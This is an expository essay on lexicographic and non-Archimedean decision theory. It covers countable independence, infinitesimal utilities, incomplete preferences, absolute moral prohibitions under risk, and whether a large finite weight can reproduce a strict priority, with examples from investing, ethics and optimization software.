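The independence axiom is stated for mixtures of two lotteries, and applying it repeatedly extends it to any finite number. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, extends it to countably many. If each lottery in one infinite list is at least as good as its counterpart in another, then mixing the lotteries in the first list must be at least as good as mixing their counterparts in the same proportions, and strictly better if some pair with positive weight differs strictly. The usual argument for independence seems to apply here too. An agent who would rather buy a property whichever of infinitely many possible events occurs has a strong reason to buy it without knowing which will occur.

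This condition excludes some preferences that assign no prize an infinite value. The St. Petersburg gamble pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected payoff is infinite, so someone who values every extra dollar equally would prefer the gamble to any one of its prizes. For that person, replacing each prize with a ticket for the same gamble is an improvement, so by countable independence the new gamble is better than the original. But the two gambles give the same final probabilities, so neither can be better than the other.

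An ascending series of infinitely better outcomes fails in the same way. In the mirror ranking, a lottery that gives outcome k with probability 1/2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, has some chance of an outcome infinitely better than any given prize. It would have to be better than all of its own prizes, so no extension of that ranking to countable lotteries can satisfy Russell's condition. The original ranking, which compares lotteries by the smallest outcome whose probability differs, does satisfy it. Its priorities run downwards from a top level, and the value at each level is a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

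Russell proves that preferences over countable lotteries satisfy the condition if and only if lexicographic sequences of linear utilities represent them, with every entry between −1 and 1 and the places arranged as in a transfinite sequence. The sequences can still be very long. Suppose the outcomes are the whole numbers plus two others, a and b, and the agent compares the chances of a only when two lotteries agree on the chance of every whole number. The level for a then comes after infinitely many others. Only the size of the set of outcomes limits how long the sequences can be.

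Dropping the Archimedean axiom therefore does not resolve the St. Petersburg paradox, contrary to a suggestion by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover that Russell discusses. An agent who accepts countable independence avoids that paradox but not Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinitely good afterlife outweighs every worldly consideration. Countable independence allows one infinitely good outcome and rules out only an endless ascending sequence of them. However, an agent who accepts it cannot value money, or lives saved, at a constant rate without limit. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to reject countable independence, even if they keep the Archimedean axiom.

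### One utility with infinitesimals

A single number can also represent a lexicographic vector if the number system contains infinitesimals. Let ε be positive but smaller than every positive real number, and represent the two-level vector (a, b) by a + bε. The difference between a + bε and c + dε is (a − c) + (b − d)ε. If a is greater than c, this difference is positive whatever b and d are, because no real multiple of ε is as large as the positive real number a − c. If a equals c, the difference has the same sign as b − d. The numbers therefore have the same order as the vectors.

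For the agent who will not risk death for a dollar, death has utility 0, surviving without the dollar has utility 1, and surviving with it has utility 1 + ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. A lottery with probability s of survival and m of getting the dollar has expected utility s + mε. Accepting a risk of death δ to get the dollar has expected utility (1 − δ)(1 + ε), which is less than 1 for every positive real δ, so the agent declines, as before.

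Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, constructs such utilities from the standard theorem, using infinite numbers. The preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and the Archimedean axiom holds among lotteries over ordinary outcomes. A further n special outcomes rank above these, each so good that any chance of it is better than everything ranked lower. The standard theorem gives the ordinary outcomes real utilities, and the special outcomes then get utilities I, I², …, Iⁿ, where I is larger than every real number. In the running example the extreme outcome is infinitely bad, so the construction is reversed, with utility −I for death, 0 for nothing and 1 for the dollar. Adding I to each and dividing by I gives 0, 1 and 1 + 1/I, which is the same scale as before with 1/I as the infinitesimal.

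Infinitely many levels need more than one infinitesimal term. Pedersen and Alexander use formal power series, which are sums of terms such as 3 + 2ε − 5ε², possibly infinite, that need not converge to anything. A series is positive if its first nonzero coefficient is positive. In the example of lotteries over whole numbers, lottery p has the utility

p(0) + p(1)ε + p(2)ε² + …,

so each exponent is a level. In the mirror example, outcome k has utility ε⁻ᵏ, and larger outcomes have larger infinite utilities. In general the exponents come from any ordered collection in which they can be added and subtracted, and the nonzero terms must sit at well-ordered exponents, as in Hausner and Wendel's theorem.

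This work builds on two theorems about ordered groups, in which elements can be added, subtracted and compared. In 1901 Otto Hölder proved in effect that an ordered group fits inside the real numbers if, for any two positive elements, some whole-number multiple of the first exceeds the second. Hans Hahn dropped that condition and showed that every ordered group whose addition is commutative fits inside a lexicographic order with one place for each order of magnitude. Two elements have the same order of magnitude if some multiple of each exceeds the other in size. Hausner and Wendel's theorem is the version of Hahn's theorem for vector spaces. Pedersen and Alexander show that every ordered vector space also fits inside a system of power series in which division is possible. If there is only one order of magnitude, the only exponent needed is 0 and the series are real numbers, so Hölder's result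 follows as a special case. Pedersen and Alexander apply their theorem to gambles on uncertain events, under a coherence condition modelled on Bruno de Finetti's test against sure loss.

Power series add little to vectors for choices between lotteries, because expected utility only requires adding utilities and multiplying them by probabilities, which vectors already allow. Multiplying infinitesimals together becomes useful only if probabilities can be infinitesimal too. The choice of infinitesimal is also largely arbitrary. A utility of 1 + 7ε or 1 + ε² for the dollar would give the same choices between lotteries with real probabilities, so the ratio of the value of a dollar to the value of survival still has no meaning beyond being infinitely small.

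### Agents who cannot compare everything

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought completeness "very dubious". They claimed that a vector-valued theory could do without it, but gave no details. McCarthy and colleagues prove such a result for transitive preferences that satisfy strong independence, with no restriction on the number of outcomes. For any such preference, there is a set of lexicographic rankings such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when it ranks at least as high in every ranking in the set. This holds because strong independence allows an unsettled comparison to be completed in either direction. If x is not at least as good as y, then x falls below y in some complete ranking that keeps all the agent's existing preferences, so x does not rank at least as high as y in every ranking.

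*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) gives the example of someone who values fame, love and money. This person judges options by two standards. One gives fame twice the weight of love, and the other does the reverse. An option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well by both standards and, if the two tie on both, has at least as much money. One unit of fame and one unit of love are then incomparable, and adding money to either doesn't change that, but two units of either are better than one unit of the other. Two lexicographic rankings suffice to represent these preferences. Both put money last, and they differ only in which standard comes first.

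Incomplete preferences can violate the Archimedean axiom even when nothing has infinite value. Without the money, the person still prefers two units of fame to one unit of love, and one unit of love to nothing. But by the standard that favours love, the two units of fame only tie with the unit of love. Any chance of getting nothing instead of the fame makes the gamble worse than the unit of love by that standard, so no gamble between two units of fame and nothing is better overall than one unit of love. For an agent with incomplete preferences, a failure of the axiom is therefore not by itself evidence of a strict priority.

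Ordinary real-valued utilities cannot always replace the levels, even if we use a set of them and count one lottery as at least as good as another when they all agree. McCarthy and colleagues show in their 2021 paper that such a representation requires mixture continuity, a relative of the Archimedean axiom. Under this condition, if every mixture of x and y with some chance of x is better than z, then y is at least as good as z. The death-and-dollar agent violates it. Let x be nothing for certain, let y be an even chance of nothing or death, and let z be an even chance of the dollar or death. Mixing any chance of x into y raises the probability of survival above one half, so the mixture is better than z. But y is worse than z, because it offers the same chance of survival without the dollar.

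### Harsanyi's theorem without continuity

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 is one of the main formal arguments for utilitarianism. It says that if each individual and society satisfy the standard axioms, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas show that much of this holds assuming only strong independence, without completeness or continuity. Society's preferences still have a vector representation that is a linear function of the individuals' representations, even for infinite populations, such as an endless series of future generations. If the population is finite and society also respects unanimous preferences in the usual ways, society's representation is a sum of individual representations.

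The sum can give one person absolute priority over another. Take two people with ordinary utilities u₁ and u₂. Society could rank lotteries lexicographically by (u₁, u₂), considering the second person's interests only when the first is indifferent. This ranking respects every unanimous preference, and it is a sum, since (u₁, u₂) = (u₁, 0) + (0, u₂). Under the standard axioms, if both weights are positive, a given loss to one person can be outweighed by a large enough gain to the other, if such a gain is available. Without continuity, the theorem allows a society in which no gain to the second person could justify any loss to the first.

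Some ethicists welcome the extra freedom. McCarthy and colleagues note that dropping continuity is one way to keep the essentials of Harsanyi's utilitarianism while avoiding what Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very good ones. The levels would then rank kinds of welfare instead of people, and no number of barely good lives could add up to the higher kind.

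## How does a strict priority behave under risk, and does it crowd out everything below it?

Blume and colleagues took their two investors from a 1971 paper by Chipman on the theory of assets. One investor's first priority is to avoid ruin, which means negative final wealth. For this investor, a final wealth of x can have the utilities (0, x) if x is negative and (1, x) otherwise. The other investor's first priority is to reach a target level of wealth w, called the "aspiration level". For this investor, a final wealth of x has the utilities (1, v(x)) if x is at least w and (0, v(x)) if it is less, where v is the ordinary utility function that breaks ties.

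Chipman applied the aspiration model to a puzzle that Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had tackled in 1948. Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, though each pays out less on average than it costs. Buying insurance suggests that they dislike risk, but buying lottery tickets suggests that they like it. Friedman and Savage explained both with a single utility function that is risk-averse at low and high levels of wealth and risk-seeking in between. With an aspiration level, v can be risk-averse at all levels of wealth.

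Suppose someone owns a $40,000 house and $10,000 in savings, wants above all to have a million dollars, and breaks ties by the expected logarithm of wealth. A $10 lottery ticket offers a one-in-a-million chance of $2 million. Its average payout is only $2, so a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer would turn it down. This person buys it because it raises the chance of having a million dollars from zero to one in a million. The house has a 1% chance of burning down, and insuring it costs $500, which is $100 more than the average loss. Insurance doesn't change the chance of having a million dollars, since a winning ticket is enough with or without the house. Insuring and not insuring therefore tie at level 1, and the person insures because that gives a higher expected logarithm of wealth at level 2.

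This only works if the person can't buy more tickets. The $500 premium would pay for fifty more, which would raise the chance of a million dollars from one in a million to 51 in a million. The person would cancel the insurance and then sell the house to buy even more tickets. People who both gamble and insure rarely do this. The higher aim has crowded out the lower one completely, and critics argue that strict priorities generally have this effect.

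### How often does level 2 matter?

Suppose an investor who puts avoiding ruin first has to choose between two portfolios. One has a 1.0000% chance of ruin and a mean wealth of $10. The other has a 1.0001% chance of ruin and a mean wealth of $10 million. The investor takes the first, giving up almost $10 million in expected wealth to avoid an extra one-in-a-million chance of ruin. The choice would be the same if the sum were larger or the difference in risk smaller.

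Expected wealth matters only when two portfolios have exactly the same chance of ruin, which is rare if that chance varies continuously with the mix of assets. The ways of dividing a fortune between three assets form a triangle, and those with the same chance of ruin as a given portfolio typically form a curve inside it. A curve has no area, so a portfolio picked at random from the triangle has zero probability of lying on it.

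Ties are more common when many options do as well as possible at level 1. If several portfolios have zero chance of ruin, the investor can choose between them by expected wealth. A strict priority works best when options can completely satisfy the higher aim in this way. But the chance of ruin has to be exactly zero, because even a one-in-a-billion chance that a bank fails is enough to break the tie. As Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, almost any contingent claim has a nonzero probability on a person's evidence.

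Even an exact tie may not last if the investor can get more information. Suppose that portfolio A has a 1% chance of ruin, while portfolio B's chance is either 0.9% or 1.1%, with equal probability. B's chance also averages 1%, so the investor chooses between them by expected wealth. An analyst then offers to find out the true figure for B. With that information, the investor would choose B if its chance of ruin is 0.9% and A otherwise, which lowers the average chance of ruin to 0.95%. The investor will therefore pay any price for the analysis, as long as paying it does not itself increase the risk of ruin, even if the analyst has only a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

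The mathematician Andrew Critch similarly argues in *VNM expected utility theory* that someone who cares first about immortality and only then about the colour of their socks should usually "keep thinking" about how the choice of socks affects immortality. The most plausible exception Critch can imagine is someone with a fixed deadline, such as a bidder in the last moments of two simultaneous eBay auctions for socks.

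Critch argues that because ties are rare, we can keep using ordinary utility theory if we interpret a utility function as recording only the strongest preferences in a given context. In a context that includes immortality, extinction, socks and ice cream, red and green socks have the same utility, which means only that the person would not give up any chance of the important things to get the green pair. When the context includes only socks and ice cream, the person has a different utility function, which gives the green pair a higher value. The standard axioms can hold within each context, and a lexicographic agent would behave in almost the same way. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, would prefer an 80% chance of living forever, plus a 0.0001% chance of a googolplex years, to an 80.0001% chance of any finite lifespan. Critch suggests that immortality may take strict priority over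 finite lifespans for him.

This explains how people can use ordinary utilities for everyday choices without weighing extinction against other goods. But it assumes those choices don't affect the more important things. If getting the green socks requires a longer drive, the choice also involves a risk of death. Leaving that risk out of the context means treating it as small enough to ignore, which is hard to do consistently.

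### Absolute prohibitions

Moral philosophers have debated the same problem for rules that no benefit can override. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider a skier who is about to cause several deaths, possibly on purpose. They ask how sure a rescuer must be that the threat is intentional before shooting, if killing the skier would otherwise be absolutely wrong. Huemer extends the problem to every view on which one kind of reason outweighs any quantity of some good, such as Derek Parfit's suggestion that no amount of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music.

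Huemer asks what these views imply when an act has only some probability of violating the higher reason. If any positive probability rules the act out, the view forbids far too much. Someone who must never break a promise, for example, can hardly ever be certain that an act does not break a forgotten one. If only certainty rules it out, the priority almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. If the threshold lies in between, two acts can each be permissible even though doing both is not.

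Lexicographic expected utility rules out any added risk to a higher priority for the sake of a lower one. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) gives a death the utilities (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). If a friend has a headache, and a short drive to buy painkillers has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, the drive has expected utilities of (−0.0000001, 0). This is worse than leaving the friend with the headache, and it would be worse however many people had headaches. In a similar example from Huemer, if great art has priority over improving lives that are barely worth living, all charitable money should go to art, because almost anyone with enough training and funding has some chance of producing a masterpiece.

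Some critics make the stronger claim that an absolutist who faces only risky options cannot choose between them. This is true if a death has infinitely negative utility. Suppose a doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, which have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing the patient. Each drug then has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory treats all three as equally good. With lexicographic utilities, the level-1 values are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor should choose the safest drug. Lee-Stronach (2018) argues in *Morality Under Risk* that most absolutists can compare acts in this way. Someone forced to play Russian roulette on another person with either five or six bullets should choose five, even if both acts are wrong.

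An agent with a strict priority can therefore still act. Staying at home also carries some risk of death, and the agent can compare that risk with the risk of driving. The problem is that the friend's headache plays no part in the comparison.

### Putting a ceiling on the lower aim

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, reply that absolutists can handle risk with orthodox expected utility theory. Lee-Stronach illustrates this with a donor who can either save a life or cure headaches. Saving a life is worth 10 units. Each headache cured adds less value than the one before, and the total approaches 10 but never reaches it. Saving a life for certain is then better than curing any number of headaches, although all the utilities are finite. But if a donation for mosquito nets has only a 1% chance of saving a life, it is worth 0.1 units. If the same money would cure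 enough headaches to be worth 5 units, the donor should cure the headaches.

The ceiling on the value of curing headaches determines how likely saving a life must be to keep its priority. If a life is worth V and the total value of curing headaches can approach but never reach L, a chance p of saving a life beats curing any number of headaches only if pV is at least L. In Lee-Stronach's example L equals V, so only certainty is enough, and curing enough headaches outweighs even a 99.9% chance of saving a life. If L were a tenth of V, any chance of 10% or more would have priority. With either ceiling, the agent maximizes an ordinary expected utility and satisfies both independence and the Archimedean axiom. The agent always prefers saving a life for certain to curing any number of headaches, but will give up a small enough chance of saving a life to cure enough headaches, so the priority is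 not strict under risk.

Martin Smith objects that a ceiling places different values on the wellbeing of different people, because curing the millionth person's headache adds far less value than curing the first person's, even though both are equally painful. Lee-Stronach discusses a related problem about which cures to count together. Suppose the donor has already given $1,000 to cure headaches and receives another $1,000. If the earlier cures count, further cures are worth only 0.001 units in Lee-Stronach's example, and the 1% chance of saving a life is the better choice. If they don't, the donor should cure headaches again.

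Neither policy works well if applied to every choice. If the count restarts with each gift, paying in instalments counts as doing more good than paying the same amount at once, even though it cures the same headaches. If the count never restarts, the value of curing a headache today depends on how many headaches people have already cured. Lee-Stronach suggests counting cures together when they compete with the same person's claim to have their life saved. This avoids the most arbitrary results, but it requires a theory of which claims compete over time, which Lee-Stronach only sketches. In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn call it untenable to say that trivial benefits can never outweigh a risk to a life, however small, but they also object to ceilings.

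### Ignoring small differences in safety

An agent could instead keep safety at level 1 but treat small differences in it as ties. Suppose that the tolerance is 0.005, and that three options have the following probabilities of a safe outcome:

| Option | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 | 1 |
| B | 0.986 | 2 |
| C | 0.982 | 3 |

A and B differ in safety by 0.004, so the agent ignores the difference and prefers B for its higher reward. For the same reason, the agent prefers C to B. But A and C differ by 0.008, which is more than the tolerance, so the agent prefers A to C. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the agent chooses, it prefers another.

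The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules of this kind in 1969 and called them lexicographic semiorders. Even with a smaller tolerance, the agent's preferences will cycle over any three options whose rewards rise while their safety falls at each step by more than half the tolerance but less than all of it. Some planning methods measure the tolerance from the safest available option. This always produces a choice, but the choice depends on which other options are available. The agent would choose C when only B and C are available, but B when A is available too.

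Rounding avoids the cycle. If the agent rounds safety to the nearest hundredth before comparing options, A and B tie at 0.99 and C rounds to 0.98, so the ranking is B, A, C. However, the boundaries are arbitrary, since a fall from 0.994 to 0.986 makes no difference while a fall from 0.986 to 0.984 is decisive. Rounding also violates independence. Let p have safety 0.986 and reward 1, and let q have safety 0.984 and reward 2. The agent prefers p, because its safety rounds to 0.99 and q's rounds to 0.98. Mixing each equally with the same option, whose safety is 0.990, gives safeties of 0.988 and 0.987. Both round to 0.99, so the agent now prefers the mixture containing q for its higher reward.

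### Setting a limit on risk

Another approach is to set a limit on risk. The agent treats all options within the limit as safe enough and chooses between them by reward. It ranks every option over the limit below every option within it, and ranks those over the limit by how risky they are. These preferences are complete and transitive, and the lower aim, reward, matters in many more choices.

However, they violate independence. Suppose the limit is a 1% risk of death. One job carries a 1.2% risk and pays $10,000, while another carries no risk and pays $1,000, so the agent prefers the safe job. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the chosen job or stays at home, with no risk and no pay. Choosing the dangerous job now carries a 0.6% risk, which is within the limit, and its expected pay is about $5,000, compared with $500 for the safe job. The agent therefore prefers the dangerous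 job, even though the coin toss gives both jobs the same chance.

Hausner's theorem implies that the agent had to violate one of the other axioms, because if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, every level is linear in probability. Under linearity, a 0.6% risk is half as bad as a 1.2% risk at the same level, so it can't be harmless if the larger risk is decisive. A lexicographic order can still represent a preference for staying within the limit, but the entry that records whether an option does so is not an expected utility.

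A limit on the risk of each act doesn't limit the total risk. Two independent acts that each have a 0.9% chance of causing a death are both within a 1% limit, but together they have about a 1.8% chance of causing at least one. For a hundred such acts, the chance is nearly 60%. If the limit applies to the combination as well, the agent may do each act whether or not they do the other, but may not do both. Huemer finds this unacceptable. A similar conflict can arise when the priority is to produce something good. Supporting either of two struggling artists may have slightly too small a chance of producing a masterpiece to take priority over helping the poor, although supporting both would have a large enough chance.

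This problem comes from the limit and would not arise for an agent who compared exact risks. If each of two independent acts adds some risk of death, that agent thinks each act is worse than a risk-free alternative and doing both is worse than doing neither, because the risks add to the level-1 loss.

One response is to apply the limit to whole sequences of acts. Huemer objects that this would rule out almost any criminal justice system if punishing the innocent is absolutely wrong. Suppose the limit is 1% and courts convict people only when the chance that they are innocent is below one in 100,000, which is a thousand times stricter. If each of a million convictions carried a one-in-100,000 chance of error, the courts would still almost certainly punish at least one innocent person. If the limit covered only the risks that each person creates, the standard of proof would depend on who is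 on the jury. With a 5% limit, one jury might need to be 95% sure that a defendant is guilty, while another might need to be 99% sure because it had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence.

The limit could instead apply to the risk that each potential victim faces. A court system may be certain to punish some innocent people and still pose only a small risk to each individual. But Huemer imagines a soldier who has two ways to end a war, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer randomly choose and destroy one of ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If the limit is 10% per person, the soldier must choose the second option, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed.

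Some absolutists restrict their prohibition to intended harms, because people might be certain of their own intentions even when they can't be certain of the consequences. Huemer replies that this still leaves open how likely a person must be to be innocent before it is wrong to harm them intentionally.

### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

The agent could leave very unlikely outcomes out of the calculation instead of limiting an option's total risk. It would then adjust the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and compare expected utilities lexicographically as usual. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this discounting and lists eight works that use it to make absolutist theories workable under risk.

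Lee-Stronach gives the example of an official who could raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy it, but public safety comes first. Raising the limit would almost certainly make pedestrians more careful, but there is a 0.1% chance that they would be careless, with a safety value of −1,000. If the limit stays the same, there is a 45% chance of carelessness, with a safety value of −2. The expected safety values are −1 for raising the limit and −0.9 for keeping it, so the official should keep it. If the official ignores the 0.1% chance, the value of raising the limit becomes 0, so the official should raise it. Lee-Stronach presents this as a solution to the problem of small risks. But the official now chooses the option with the lower expected safety value, even though safety is supposed to come first, and would do so even if passengers gained nothing.

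Lee-Stronach defends ignoring such chances as a policy. People have limited time and attention, so the official should use whatever threshold leads to the best results on average, with safety first and passenger satisfaction as the tie-breaker. This may be good advice for someone who would otherwise waste time on conspiracy theories. However, it doesn't give passenger satisfaction any more weight, because the strict priority now applies to the choice of policy instead of to individual decisions. If one threshold is even slightly better for safety than another, the official must use it, however dissatisfied passengers are. As Lee-Stronach acknowledges, the defence also depends on human limitations and might not apply to a more capable decision-maker.

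A threshold for ignoring improbable outcomes can also give different answers depending on what counts as one outcome. Martin Smith imagines a pile of ten million identical-looking pills, of which ten are poisonous and the rest cure headaches. Suppose an agent may ignore outcomes with a probability below one in five million. If "handing over a poisonous pill" is a single outcome, its probability is one in a million, so the agent can't ignore it and must not hand over a pill. If each poisonous pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and the agent can ignore them all. If each harmless pill is a separate outcome too, the agent can ignore all ten million outcomes and has none left to evaluate. Lexicographic expected utility without a threshold gives the same answer in every case, because dividing an outcome doesn't change its total probability.

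Lee-Stronach's version avoids the last of these results by ignoring a possibility only if it is much less likely than the most likely one, so at least one possibility always remains. But dividing outcomes more finely can still change which ones fall below the threshold. Lee-Stronach replies that a moral theory should specify how to describe a decision, such as whether an official cares about risks to particular people or about the risk that anyone will die. Settling the description removes the contradiction by leaving only one answer, but the choice of description can determine whether handing over a pill is permissible.

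Martin Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability. An outcome is abnormal if it would require special explanation. A fatal accident on a short drive in a working car would require one, such as a sudden loss of consciousness, but picking a poisonous pill at random from a pile that contains some would not. Dividing an outcome into parts can make every part less probable, but at least one part remains as abnormal as the whole, because "X or Y" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of X and Y. The agent may therefore make the drive but must not hand over a pill, however the pills are counted.

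This makes the theory stable, but it separates the acceptability of a risk from its size. If only one of the ten million pills were poisonous, handing one over would be as likely to kill someone as the drive, but the agent could ignore only the risk from the drive. The rule about "X or Y" also means that ignorable risks never add up to one too large to ignore. A hundred million independent drives, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of a death, would almost certainly kill someone. But a death on at least one drive is no less abnormal than the least abnormal of the individual deaths, so an agent who can ignore the risk of each drive can ignore the risk of them all.

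Huemer thinks it is better to give up strict priority. If certainly violating the higher reason has a large but finite weight W, a probability p of violating it has weight pW. Small risks then matter little on their own, but many of them together can be decisive. The higher reason would still prevail except in extreme circumstances, but a large enough quantity of the lesser good could outweigh it.

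## Can one large finite weight do the work of a strict priority?

Huemer's alternative to a strict priority gives the higher aim a large but finite weight. The agent ranks options by M·u₁ + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the expected utilities at levels 1 and 2 and M is the weight. This sum is itself an expected utility, so the agent satisfies all four standard axioms. With a large enough M, the agent may still choose exactly as a lexicographic agent would. How large M must be depends on the options.

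### The weight a fixed menu needs

Take a finite menu of lotteries. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference in level-1 utility between any two of them, and let R be the largest difference in level-2 utility. If M is greater than R/δ, the sum M·u₁ + u₂ ranks the whole menu lexicographically. When p has higher level-1 utility than q, the level-1 term puts p ahead by at least Mδ, which is more than R, and level 2 can reduce that lead by at most R. When p and q tie at level 1, their M·u₁ terms are equal, so the ranking depends only on u₂. If all the lotteries tie at level 1, δ is undefined and any M works.

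For example, suppose an agent puts survival first and expected wealth second. The available survival probabilities come in steps of 0.001, and expected wealth ranges from 0 to 100. Then M must exceed 100/0.001, or 100,000. If M is 200,000, each step in survival probability is worth 200 units of wealth, twice the largest possible difference in expected wealth.

A weight smaller than R/δ is sometimes enough. M only has to exceed the largest ratio of level-2 loss to level-1 gain between any two options, and that ratio equals R/δ only if the two options closest in survival are also the furthest apart in wealth.

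*A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) applies the same calculation to a company that sends technicians to repair jobs. The company first maximizes the total minutes of work done in a day and then minimizes the cost of staff and travel. The weight on minutes is the largest possible rise in cost divided by the smallest possible change in total working time, plus one. That rise is calculated as if every vehicle drove all day on the road that costs most per minute. Although this assumption is extreme, the paper constructs a case in which one extra minute of work raises costs by the full amount.

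With more than two levels, a common method gives the lowest level a weight of 1, the next a weight of N, the next N² and so on. If N is 200,000, the top of three levels has a weight of 40 billion.

Much smaller weights are enough if a plan either satisfies or breaks each rule, since the smallest step is then 1. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 work for four such rules, because 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses this type of reward, so satisfying one driving rule outweighs satisfying all the rules below it. But when the planner compares probabilities, the steps can again be smaller than 1. With weights of 4 and 2, a planner that maximized expected reward would give up a 40% chance of satisfying the top rule to raise its chance of satisfying the second from 0 to 100%.

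### Adding one more option

Now suppose that the agent with a weight of 200,000 receives a new option, C, whose survival probability differs from A's by only 0.0001.

| Option | Survival | Wealth | 200,000·u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9900 | 0 | 198,000 |
| B | 0.9890 | 100 | 197,900 |
| C | 0.9899 | 100 | 198,080 |

The weight ranks A and B as intended, but it ranks C above A, although A offers the better chance of survival. With C included, δ is 0.0001 and M would have to exceed a million. A weight of a million and one would be enough for these three options, but it could be too small if another option were added.

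Every finite weight fails for some pair of lotteries. Let x and y tie at level 1, with x better at level 2, and let z be worse than both at level 1. A mixture that gives z with probability ε > 0 and x otherwise is worse than y at level 1, however small ε is, so a lexicographic agent prefers y. But as ε shrinks, the mixture's weighted value approaches that of x, which is higher than that of y, so the weighted agent prefers the mixture when ε is small enough. In the death-and-dollar example, an agent with weight M accepts any risk of death below 1/(M + 1) to get the dollar. With a weight of 200,000, the threshold is one in 200,001.

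A large enough finite weight on level 1 ranks any given pair of lotteries correctly, but no single finite weight works for every pair. On a finite menu, the agent can use the largest weight that any pair needs. Across all lotteries, the weights needed have no upper bound. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues make this point about ranked rules for self-driving cars in *Lexicographic Descent* (2024), so their algorithm keeps shrinking the relative weights of the lower rules while it searches for a plan. An infinitesimal weight on level 2 would work for all lotteries, but it is not a real number.

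A weight can also fail because R grows. If an option offered 300 units of wealth for a loss of 0.001 in survival, the agent with a weight of 200,000 would take it, since that loss counts for only 200. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) studies this problem for a neural network that has to care for others while pursuing its own reward. A fixed penalty for harm can be enough if the network's own rewards have a known bound, but no fixed penalty works for arbitrary rewards. Balogh instead uses a veto, which removes unacceptable actions before the network compares rewards.

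### Choosing the best option is easier than ranking them all

An agent who only needs to find the best option can sometimes use a finite weight even on an infinite menu. If the agent could choose any lottery over death, nothing and the dollar, every positive M would correctly rank getting the dollar for certain first, although no M ranks all these lotteries correctly.

More generally, a large enough weight gives the lexicographic optimum of any linear program that has one. In a linear program, the aims and constraints are all linear, so the menu has flat sides and straight edges. Along each edge, the agent trades one aim for the other at a constant rate. There are finitely many edges, so a finite weight can exceed all these rates. Earlier bounds on the weight depended on the limits in the constraints, such as the size of a budget. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*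 (2025) proves a bound that doesn't depend on these limits, so a planner can keep the same weight when the budget changes.

On a curved menu, no finite weight may reproduce a strict priority. Suppose the agent can set a dial to any x between 0 and 1/2, which gives a probability x of getting the dollar and a probability 1 − x² of surviving. The lexicographic agent sets the dial to 0. The weighted agent maximizes M(1 − x²) + x and sets it to 1/(2M). Near zero, turning the dial up slightly lowers the chance of survival by much less than it raises the chance of the dollar, so the weighted agent takes some risk at any finite M.

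### Very large weights on a computer

An enormous starting weight would cover most later menus as well, but it can cause rounding errors because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart. If M·u₁ is about that large, adding 5 to u₂ may leave the stored total unchanged. The lower aim then has no effect, even when level 1 ties.

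Optimization software runs into trouble well before that. *A column-generation approach* lists slow convergence, rounding errors and loss of precision among the effects of large weights. Penlington and colleagues add that a steep penalty on the top rule can stop a search from exploring plans that would help with the lower ones. Software also usually accepts solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny tolerance, and *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) warns that a solver free to choose the weights can exploit this tolerance by making them excessively large. But capping the weights can exclude good solutions. A solution is Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves on it for some aim without doing worse on another. The paper describes problems of pairing up 2n items in which one such solution maximizes a weighted sum only if the first weight is at least (n − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ times the last, which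 is almost 400 million times for n = 10.

The usual alternative is to optimize one level at a time. The technician planner first finds the most minutes of work the teams can do, then adds that total as a constraint and minimizes cost. This avoids the large weight, but it did not always give better results. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* compared both versions under two formulations of the problem, in tests with 150 jobs, 30 vehicles and an eight-hour limit on computing time. With the formulation that builds whole routes, both versions matched the best known total of working minutes in 14 of 15 cases, but the level-by-level version matched the best known cost in 11 cases and the weighted version in 4. With the more direct formulation, the weighted version matched the best total of minutes in 11 cases and the level-by-level version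 in 6.

### Can choices reveal a strict priority?

Suppose an observer records finitely many choices that a lexicographic agent makes from finite menus. The record contains finitely many lotteries, so some finite weight M reproduces the agent's ranking of them all. A standard expected-utility maximizer with that weight would have made the same choices.

The same argument works for any finite number of levels. Together with Hausner's theorem, it implies that if a finite record of choices between lotteries over finitely many outcomes is consistent with completeness, transitivity and independence, it is also consistent with the Archimedean axiom.

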